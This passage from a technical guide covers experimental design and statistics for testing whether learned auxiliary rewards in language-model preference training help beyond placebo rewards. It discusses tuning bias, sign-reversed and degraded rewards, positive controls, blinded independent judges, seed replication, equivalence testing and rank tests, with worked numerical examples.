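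To measure the resulting bias, Liu took ten shuffled versions of a circuit, labelled one "real" and compared it with the others, keeping only the settings under which the "real" one performed well. This selection alone gave it an average advantage for all six kinds of shuffle, although for one kind the interval included zero. In the circuit that tracks the fly's heading, one kind of shuffle produced a false advantage of 0.18. The actual wiring had beaten the same kind of shuffle by 0.42, so selection may account for more than 40% of that result. When each version had its own settings, the differences were about as large as the variation between seeds.

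Liu also gives a formula for normally distributed scores. If the two arms' scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the expected false advantage is σ(1 − ρ)k. The factor k is 0.80 if the experimenter keeps the half of the settings that work best for one arm, and 1.75 for the best tenth. If σ is 4 points and ρ is 0.5, the expected false advantage is 1.6 points for the best half and 3.5 for the best tenth, as large as many of the gains that researchers report for auxiliary rewards.

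A preference experiment can include the same test. The experimenter trains several placebo runs, treats some of them as the learned-reward arm, and puts every run through the full procedure, including tuning, checkpoint selection and judging. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. If the group standing in for the learned reward keeps winning, the procedure favours that arm.

The remedy is to give each arm the same number of attempts at tuning shared settings such as the learning rate. The weight λ is an exception, because the placebo takes its value from the learned reward. Tuning each arm separately can still lead to settings that nobody would use. In Liu's model of the fly's learning centre, the real wiring beat one shuffle by 0.09 when each had its own settings. It lost by 0.09 when Liu allowed only settings consistent with data from real flies, although the model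 with the real wiring often failed to learn under those settings. In preference training, the equivalent would be to exclude settings under which the policy drifts further than a developer would accept.

All arms should start from a model with no previous training on the learned reward. Liu's model of fly vision shows how much earlier training can affect a comparison. A mirror image of the real wiring can perform almost as well as the original if the model's other parameters suit it. But with parameters trained on the original wiring, the mirror image did worse than scrambled wiring in all 50 trained copies of the model.

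The choice of checkpoint can also reverse a ranking. In the one copy that Liu retrained longest, the mirror image had the lowest error of three wirings at the final checkpoint, but the highest when Liu compared each wiring's best checkpoint. The experimenter should fix the rule for choosing checkpoints before training and evaluate every arm equally often.

### Reverse the reward's sign

If the learned reward and the placebo perform equally well, the reward's content may be useless, or the experiment may be unable to detect its effect. One test is to reverse the sign of the auxiliary reward, so that the policy earns reward for what it should avoid. Luan and colleagues did this twice, using a hand-written rule to score Connect Four moves. Every arm used the result of the game as the base reward.

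| Auxiliary reward | Wins in the short control | Wins in the longer control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 150 (32.0%) | 103 of 180 (57.2%) |
| Rule | 56 of 150 (37.3%) | 84 of 180 (46.7%) |
| Reversed rule | 58 of 150 (38.7%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |

The short control had five seeds, each with only 20 training games. Reversing the rule did no harm, so this experiment can't show whether the direction of the reward mattered. Without the reversed arm, a reader might have credited a 5-point gain to the rule's advice.

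The longer control used three seeds, each trained for 20,000 games. Reversing the reward reduced every seed to between one and three wins out of 60, so the policy was responding to the reward's direction. Yet the original rule did worse than no auxiliary reward in two seeds and tied in the third. A flaw in the rule may partly explain this. Luan and colleagues later found that it gave credit for blocking a threat even when the opponent could still win on the next move.

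A reversed learned reward would be a useful extra arm in a preference experiment, especially in a pilot. If it does as well as the original, the training is too short or the reward isn't reaching the policy. It can't replace the placebo, because it contains all of the learned reward's information with the opposite sign. Passing this test also doesn't show that the experiment can detect small effects, since an experiment that detects a drop of 54 points may still miss a gain of 3.

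### Remove the content by degrees

A dose-response check weakens the learned reward's content in steps to see whether the improvement shrinks with it. Wu did this by swapping the labels in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the reward models' training pairs. The accuracy of the smaller of two reward models fell by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points at 10%, 20% and 30%, and then by 17.4 points at 50%, where it was no better than chance.

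The reward signal weakened much sooner than accuracy did. Wu measured its strength as the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much signal remains, because a pair counts as correct whenever the preferred response scores higher, however small the gap.

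But a smaller gap doesn't always mean less content. If the spread of a reward model's scores halves but the ranking of responses stays the same, GRPO can restore the lost strength when the base rewards in a group are equal. The ranking is a better guide to content. The smaller model ranked 11% of pairs differently from its uncorrupted version at the lowest dose, 20% at the 30% dose and 44% at the 50% dose. In a training experiment, the scores should have the same spread at every dose, so that only the ranking changes.

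Wu also tested the reward models with best-of-N selection on 200 prompts, choosing among up to 64 responses. With clean labels, the selected responses scored 0.335 higher than random ones. With half the labels swapped, selection did no better than random sampling. The clean reward model assigned these scores, so the drop shows that the corrupted models' rankings no longer matched its rankings, but it isn't independent evidence that the responses got worse. Wu didn't train a policy on any of these rewards.

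It also matters which labels are swapped. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model disagreed with its clean version on 40% of test pairs, almost as often as after swapping half of all pairs at random. When Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps, it disagreed on only 23%. Choosing pairs at random keeps the dose comparable from one step to the next.

### Add a signal known to work

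A positive control is an arm with a signal that should produce an effect. In another example from neuroscience, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used four tests, together called L-PACT, to compare the internal activity of language models with brain recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the tests. Either the models' activity doesn't correspond to the recordings in the required way, or the tests are impossible to pass.

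Jia planted an artificial signal in simulated data, and it passed all four tests. Jia also replaced the language model with one brain recording and compared it with another. This control passed on all nine measures in a dataset with repeated recordings, but on none in a second dataset, which compared different people. A language model's failure on the second dataset is therefore weak evidence, since even another person's brain recording failed. Jia ran only two of the four tests with this control, so it remains unclear whether any real data could pass all four.

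In preference training, the positive control can be an auxiliary reward built from the evaluator's own scores. If this reward can't beat the placebo, a learned reward's failure to beat the placebo isn't evidence against the learned reward. The positive control isn't independent of the evaluator, but that is acceptable because it only tests whether the experiment can detect an improvement over the placebo.

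A positive control should be about as strong as the effect being tested and should be measured at the same level of detail. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), which includes physiological measurements of people, found no effect in individuals, although its positive controls had worked. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. Similarly, a positive control that works on average over all prompts doesn't show that an experiment could detect a benefit on a subset such as medical questions.

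Adding a known signal at increasing strengths shows how large an effect must be for the experiment to detect it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this after a negative result about measurements of partly trained networks. The analysis detected the added signal at a strength of 1 but not at 0.5. On a common scale, the threshold was 0.710, while the real measurements reached only 0.092. The negative result therefore rules out a strong signal, but the analysis could have missed one several times larger than the one measured.

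An experimenter can do the same with a permuted reward by keeping the evaluator's scores in their correct order for a share of the groups, perhaps 10%, then 25%, then 50%. The smallest share that beats the fully permuted reward is the experiment's threshold. Without such a test, the threshold is unknown, as *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) acknowledges about its own null result.

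### Test the rule for declaring success

The rule that turns results into a verdict also needs testing, because a useless model can satisfy some rules. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where researchers look for simplified models of chaotic systems and commonly require that the simplified model predict its own future. A model that sets everything to zero does this perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 systems. In preference training, a rising reward is an equally uninformative criterion. In Wu's best-of-N test, the chosen responses' scores rose with N even under the reward model trained on coin-toss labels.

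Other rules reject almost everything, including real signals. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) compared ways to detect extra information inside a network. One method gave no false alarms, but it found a planted signal at most once in 20 attempts. A simpler linear test gave at most four false alarms in 200 and found a signal of about the same strength every time.

The experimenter should therefore apply the rule to pairs of identical arms and to planted effects, and count how often it detects a difference. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did both for tests of AI agents' security. Among 52 pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, three showed a significant difference at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. For one agent, the analysis detected a planted improvement of 1 point in 10% of simulated repeats,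 one of 3 points in 65%, and one of 5 points in all of them.

### The evaluator is independent and blind

The evaluator shouldn't share a source with the learned reward or the placebo. If the same AI model labelled the preference data and later judges the responses, the learned-reward arm may win because its policy learned that model's preferences. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) explains that judges can prefer the outputs of related models, so their agreement isn't independent verification. Similarly, a judge that favours long answers gives a length placebo an unfair advantage over a permuted one.

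*CoEval* (2026) excludes any judge that comes from the same company as the model under test, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends a judge from a different model family when comparing vendors. Using a different family matters less in a placebo comparison because all the arms start from the same model, so any family preference should mostly cancel out. It matters more that the judge is unrelated to the reward model and its labels.

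The test items should be new too. Luan and colleagues report that a revised AI scorer for a simple form of poker was right on 20 of 24 test positions, but all 24 had already appeared during its development. The equivalent error in a preference experiment would be testing the arms on prompts from the reward model's training set.

The judges of the responses may have expectations about the arms. Blinding them means removing arm names, putting the responses in random order and giving them all the same layout. If a judge sees two responses side by side, each arm should come first equally often. When classifying 200 explanations written by people, Wu similarly removed the trial identifiers and presented the explanations in random order.

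A review is weaker evidence of accuracy when the reviewer has seen the computed answers. Luan and colleagues had a person label 60 Connect Four moves without seeing those answers, and 55 of the labels matched the corrected rule. After the reviewer saw the answers and used AI assistance, all 60 matched. The five changes were probably right, because the original instructions had conflicted with the rule. But only the 55 matches come from a blind review, and Luan and colleagues don't treat the later 60 as an independent measure of accuracy.

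Judges can sometimes tell which policy wrote a response even when names are removed. If one policy always writes lists, a person who has seen a few labelled examples can recognize its responses. Judges should therefore not know which habits the experimenter expects from each arm. The experimenter should also decide which failed runs to exclude before learning which arm they belong to.

A judge can be inconsistent without being biased. *Beyond Leaderboards* reports one test in which an AI judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even with the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. If a judge were wrong at random 9% of the time, two verdicts on the same item would differ in about 16% of cases, and a true win rate of 60% would appear as 58%. Random errors make real differences harder to detect but don't favour either arm.

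### Checklist

| Stage | Check | The control fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Write down the claim and the information it credits | The placebo contains that information |
| Planning | Fix the tuning budget, the checkpoint rule and the rule for success | An arm gets more attempts, or the rules change after the results are in |
| Planning | Compare the sources of the rewards, the judge and the test prompts | The judge or the prompts helped to create either reward |
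| Pilot | Correlate the placebo with the learned reward, the judge's scores and length | It has a correlation that the claim doesn't allow |
| Pilot | Recompute one batch's loss by hand in each arm | The result differs from the logged loss, or the arms use different formulas |
| Pilot | Reverse the learned reward's sign | The reversed reward does as well as the original |
| Pilot | Add a known signal at rising strength | The experiment misses an effect as large as the one in question |
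| Training | Compute advantages with and without the auxiliary term | The change is close to zero, or differs between the arms |
| Training | Record the spread within groups, and the smoothness of rewards that vary by position | The placebo drifts away from the learned reward |
| Training | Count the updates, prompts and sampled responses in each arm | The totals differ |
| Evaluation | Hide the arms' names and randomize the order of responses | The judge or the experimenter knows which arm is which |
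| Evaluation | Put two sets of placebo runs through the whole procedure | The set treated as the learned reward consistently wins |

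## Run enough trainings and read the result

Even with a valid placebo, a comparison shows little if each arm consists of one trained model. Retraining an arm with another random seed produces a different model, and the two can differ by more than the reward's effect.

### The training run is the unit of replication

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. Both arms earned a reward for correct decisions, and one also earned a bonus when its decision depended on its own written reasoning. To measure this dependence, they counted how often the decision changed when neutral filler replaced the reasoning, and subtracted how often it changed when the model kept the first half of the reasoning. The table gives the result for three runs of each arm.

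| Run | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Accuracy reward and bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

All six results, including the negative one, were statistically significant when tested over the individual conversations. An experimenter with only the second run of each arm would have seen an apparent gain of 0.180 from the bonus, and one with only the third run would have seen an apparent loss of 0.047.

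A significance test over test items estimates how the same two models would compare on new items. It can't estimate how two newly trained models would compare. With n runs per arm and m test prompts, the variance of the measured difference is roughly

a/n + b/m

where a reflects variation between runs and b variation between prompts. Suppose one run per arm contributes a standard deviation of 3 points and 500 prompts contribute 1.5, for a total of 3.4. Doubling the prompts lowers the total to 3.2, while doubling the runs lowers it to 2.6.

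Other studies found similar disagreements between runs. In *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026), one comparison between two kinds of training data gave a difference of +16.7 points with one seed and −4.2 with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points over three seeds, more than any change to the data or recipe had produced. The share of reasoning in Greek was 100% in all three, so some outcomes can be measured with far fewer runs than others.

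The simplest remedy is to average the difference over prompts within each seed, then treat those averages as the data. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) does this with five seeds per arm. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, an alternative that resamples seeds and test items together. Accounting for seeds can change the conclusion. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a difference of 0.0037 had an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075 when the researchers averaged over seeds before resampling. With hierarchical resampling, the interval was −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and they reported no effect.

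### Pair the arms

Experimenters can reduce the noise by training the arms in matched sets. Within a set, every arm starts from the same weights, trains on the same prompts in the same order, uses the same random seed and answers the same test prompts. The analysis then uses only the differences within sets. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) matches its arms on prompts, data order, optimizer and number of updates, and varies only the labels.

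If two arms' scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ across seeds, the difference within a pair has the variance

s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With σ at 2 points, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.8 when ρ is 0 and 1.3 when ρ is 0.8.

In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) found correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy whose government learned tax policies with or without a basic income. In one comparison over 22 seeds, the estimated effect on an index of wealth inequality was −0.039. The interval was −0.097 to 0.018 without pairing and −0.052 to −0.027 with it.

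Language-model training may benefit less from shared seeds. A shared seed can make the arms' first responses identical, but once their weights differ, the same random numbers lead to different texts. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) found no benefit from shared seeds in a case study of image models, where two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.878 with a shared seed and 0.876 without one. The seed may not even fix the result of a single run, because exact repeatability on GPUs is often impractical, according to *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*.

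When the correlation is zero, pairing slightly widens the confidence interval in experiments with few runs, although Sharma describes it as having no downside. With five runs per arm, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way in a paired analysis and 2.31 in an unpaired one, because five differences give a poorer estimate of the noise than ten scores. Matching the prompts and their order is still worthwhile, since it prevents one arm from getting easier material.

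### Draw several placebos

If the placebo stays fixed throughout a run, as an untrained network does, each matched set needs a different one. Five runs that share one untrained network measure only the effect of that network. The second experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* similarly used a separate random schedule of answers and rewards for each of its 16 pairs.

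The seed may also explain little of the variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined three separate draws of training data with eight seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs. About 30% of runs failed badly. At that rate, there is a 17% chance that none of five runs will fail this way, so one arm can look much better than another by luck.

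### Fix the comparison and the number of runs in advance

For a claim about content, the primary comparison is the learned-reward arm minus the placebo arm, L − P. The experimenter should choose the outcome measure, the checkpoint rule and the statistical test before training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) shows how much a p-value can depend on whether the result was predicted in advance. Of three reward formulas, the one that accepted only exact answers came last with all three seeds. If the researchers had predicted this, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the formulas were equally good) would have been (1/3)³, or 0.037. They hadn't, so the relevant probability is that any one of the three formulas would come last every time, which is 0.111. The result also depended on comparing all the runs at the same point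 in training. At each seed's own stopping point, the formula came last with only two of the three seeds.

Each comparison can use the usual 5% threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, because the learned reward has to beat both the placebo and the no-auxiliary arm. A correction is necessary if success on any one of several outcomes would be enough.

An unpaired experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level needs about

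n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

runs per arm. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds in reinforcement learning. Detecting a gain of 5 points would then take 16 runs per arm, 3 points would take 44, and 2 points would take 99. For paired runs, s² replaces 2σ², so a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the 99 to about 20. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds.

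### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter trains five matched sets of three arms and measures the percentage of responses that judges prefer. N is the no-auxiliary arm.

| Difference in points | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L − N | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.56 to 3.24 |
| L − P | 1.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.21 to 1.81 |
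| P − N | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.36 to 2.84 |

Each interval is the mean plus or minus t · s / √n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and t is 2.776 for five pairs. For L − P, s is 0.815, which gives a margin of 2.776 × 0.815 / √5 = 1.01.

The first row supports using the recipe, because adding the learned reward raised the score by about 3 points with every seed. The second row doesn't settle whether the content helps, because the data are compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit of 1.8 points, well over half of the total gain. The third row shows that the placebo also improved the model, so not all of the 2.9-point gain can be credited to the preference judgements.

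With the same standard deviation, 13 pairs would narrow the L − P interval to about plus or minus 0.5. If the mean stayed at 0.8, the interval would be roughly 0.3 to 1.3, and the content would have a measurable benefit. But five pairs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value were twice as large, the experiment would need more than 40 pairs for the same precision. The experimenter should choose the number of pairs in advance and stop there, because adding pairs until the interval excludes zero makes a false positive more likely.

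With so few pairs, the conclusion can depend on the choice of test. For L − P, a two-sided t-test gives p = 0.093, while a one-sided test gives p = 0.047. A simple bootstrap, which resamples the five differences with replacement, gives an interval of 0.14 to 1.42. This excludes zero, but bootstrap intervals from five values tend to be too narrow. A sign test, which uses only the direction of each difference, can't confirm even the gain over N, because five differences that all agree give a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. An experimenter who picked a test after seeing these numbers could support either conclusion about the content.

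### Test whether the content adds too little to matter

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the content is useless. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for claims of no meaningful effect. The experimenter first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference could exceed that margin in either direction. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the two arms are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin.

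Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin themselves, because no statistical rule can supply it. For a preference reward, it could be the smallest improvement that would justify paying for the labels. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin beforehand, since one chosen afterwards can be made wide enough for any result to count as equivalent.

Suppose the margin in the example is 1 point. The 90% interval for L − P is 0.02 to 1.58, which extends past the margin, so the experimenter can't claim that the content adds too little to matter. With 13 pairs, a mean of 0.1 and the same standard deviation, the interval would be −0.30 to 0.50, and the experimenter could make that claim. A very large experiment could find a gain of 0.3 points, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.5. That gain would be real but too small to justify the labels.

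Showing equivalence takes more runs than many experiments have. In the case study of image models, two methods with two seeds each were far from passing the equivalence test (p = 0.28 in the paired version). A developer who only wants to know whether it is safe to drop the labels can use a non-inferiority test, which has one limit instead of two. It only needs to rule out that the learned reward is better than the placebo by more than the margin.

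### Rank one learned run among many placebo runs

An experimenter can also train one model with the learned reward and many with placebos, each with its own seed and its own placebo. If the learned reward is no better than a placebo, its run is equally likely to finish in any position. When b of the m placebo runs score at least as high as the learned run,

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the run trained on the learned reward beats all 19 placebo runs, p = 1/20 = 0.05. If it loses to one of them, p = 0.10. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* uses ten placebos, which is too few to reach 0.05 in a single comparison.

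The 1 in the formula counts the learned run itself. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many genetics papers left it out and used b/m, which can give an impossible p-value of zero. By their error-rate formula, using b/m with 20 placebo runs and a 5% threshold would produce false positives 9.5% of the time (2/21).

The learned run must also go through the same procedure as the placebo runs. If an experimenter trains three learned runs and compares only the best one with the 19 placebos, that run will beat them all by chance 3 times in 22.

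The rank test needs a large effect. The best of 19 runs is typically about 1.8 standard deviations above their average, so the learned reward has to add roughly that much for an even chance of passing the test. Splitting the same 20 runs equally between the two arms would detect an effect of 1.3 standard deviations about 80% of the time. The rank test is more useful for best-of-N selection, where an experimenter can rescore the same responses with hundreds of permuted rewards using almost no extra compute.

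### Reading Gwak and Ritter's results

In an October 2026 study, Gwak and Ritter compared their uncertainty score, UID-Conj, with unmodified training and with random scores. The table gives the differences in percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, with 95% intervals. F1 measures how well the model identifies flawed solutions, and the last row averages three mathematics and science benchmarks not used in training.

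| Outcome | UID-Conj minus no auxiliary reward | UID-Conj minus random scores |
|---|---|---|
| CriticBench accuracy | 1.24 (0.20 to 2.32) | 0.00 (−1.00 to 1.00) |
| CriticBench F1 | 1.58 (0.18 to 3.01) | 0.12 (−1.19 to 1.50) |
| Three held-out benchmarks | 1.22 (−0.25 to 2.85) | 1.23 (−0.06 to 2.54) |

On CriticBench, there is no evidence that the uncertainty score's content caused the gain, but the results don't rule out that it contributed. The interval for accuracy is consistent with a true content effect of 0.9 points, which would be most of the 1.24-point gain. On the held-out benchmarks, the random scores brought no average gain, so any benefit would have to come from the content, but both intervals include zero.

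These intervals leave out variation between training runs. Gwak and Ritter's closest equivalent to a second run used a different training dataset. There, UID-Conj again beat the random scores on average across the four mathematics and science benchmarks (29.65% against 28.43%), but the random scores did better on CriticBench F1 (63.86 against 63.19). On the larger Qwen3-4B, UID-Conj and unmodified training both averaged 39.59% on the four benchmarks, and Gwak and Ritter did not test random scores.

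An appendix also reports results for a stricter control, the permuted UID-Conj values. Averaged over three mathematics and science benchmarks, unmodified training scored 31.59%, random scores 32.04%, permuted values 33.50% and UID-Conj 33.76%. Permuted values therefore improved on unmodified training by 1.91 points, and UID-Conj by 2.17. The difference between them comes entirely from AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, where UID-Conj got two more answers right out of 150. Permuted values did slightly better on the other two benchmarks. Gwak and Ritter conclude that the real scores add a benefit, but differences this small between single runs are very weak evidence for that.

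Their strongest result comes from weighted fine-tuning, which gave more weight to responses with higher UID-Conj scores. It beat equal weighting by 1.93 points (0.44 to 3.44). About 60% of that difference comes from AIME, which counts as much in the average as a benchmark with 272 problems. When every problem counts equally, the difference falls to 0.98 (−0.30 to 2.29). The control also gave every response the same weight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of uneven weighting. A placebo arm that randomly shuffled the same uneven weights among the responses would show whether the scores mattered.

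In the DPO experiment, models trained on randomly ordered pairs of correct responses still beat the base model by 1.87 points on average. The fine-tuning that every DPO arm received, but the base model did not, explains little of this gain. On the three benchmarks where Gwak and Ritter measured it, fine-tuning added 0.23 points, while random DPO finished 2.60 points above the base model. The rest of that gain came from AIME, with 11 more correct answers out of 150. Those extra answers could come from chance variation in a single run, or from an accidental preference in the one random set of 413 training pairs. UID-Conj's pairs beat the random ones by 1.25 points, with an interval of −0.90 to 3.47.

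### What each pattern of results permits

In this table, ">" means the interval for the difference excludes zero, and "=" means the arms passed an equivalence test. If neither holds, the comparison is unresolved and no row applies.

| Pattern | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| L > P > N | The recipe works, and both its delivery and its content contribute |
| L > P, P = N | The recipe works, and its content accounts for the gain |
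| L = P, both > N | The recipe works, but the content adds nothing that matters under this delivery |
| P > L > N | The recipe works, but it would work better without this content |
| P < N < L | The recipe works and needs its content, but L − P overstates the benefit because the placebo does harm |
| P < N, L = N | The recipe brings no benefit, and its content only offsets the harm from delivery |
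| L = P = N | The auxiliary reward makes no difference that matters, provided the experiment could have detected one |

The invented example meets only part of the first row, because L − P is unresolved. Gwak and Ritter's CriticBench results resemble the third row but don't establish it, because they lack repeated runs and an equivalence test. A significant gain over N for L but not for P also doesn't show that L > P. For example, if L beats N by 2.0 points (0.1 to 3.9) and P beats N by 1.5 (−0.4 to 3.4), only L's gain is significant, but L is just half a point ahead of P.

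Claiming that a placebo reward harms a model requires as much evidence as claiming that a real reward does. At each of two checkpoints tested by Mao and colleagues, all eight coin-toss runs lost accuracy. Each result had a p-value of 0.008 on its own, but neither was significant after correction for the number of tests. Even a large effect can miss significance when there are very few runs. In the same experiments, correct rewards beat random ones by up to 98.5 points, yet p was 0.5 because only two runs per checkpoint used correct rewards.

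When all three arms score the same, comparing them with the untrained model shows whether the base reward had any effect. Mendi and Bent's model scored 0.536 on their main measure before training, 0.520 after training with the accuracy reward alone, and 0.500 and 0.549 in versions trained with the bonus. They traced the failure to prompts on which the model made the same wrong decision in every sampled response, so GRPO had no differences to learn from. Increasing the effective gradient by an estimated five to ten times didn't help. A placebo arm would probably have scored about the same, but that would be little evidence about the bonus's effect when the base reward can teach the model something.
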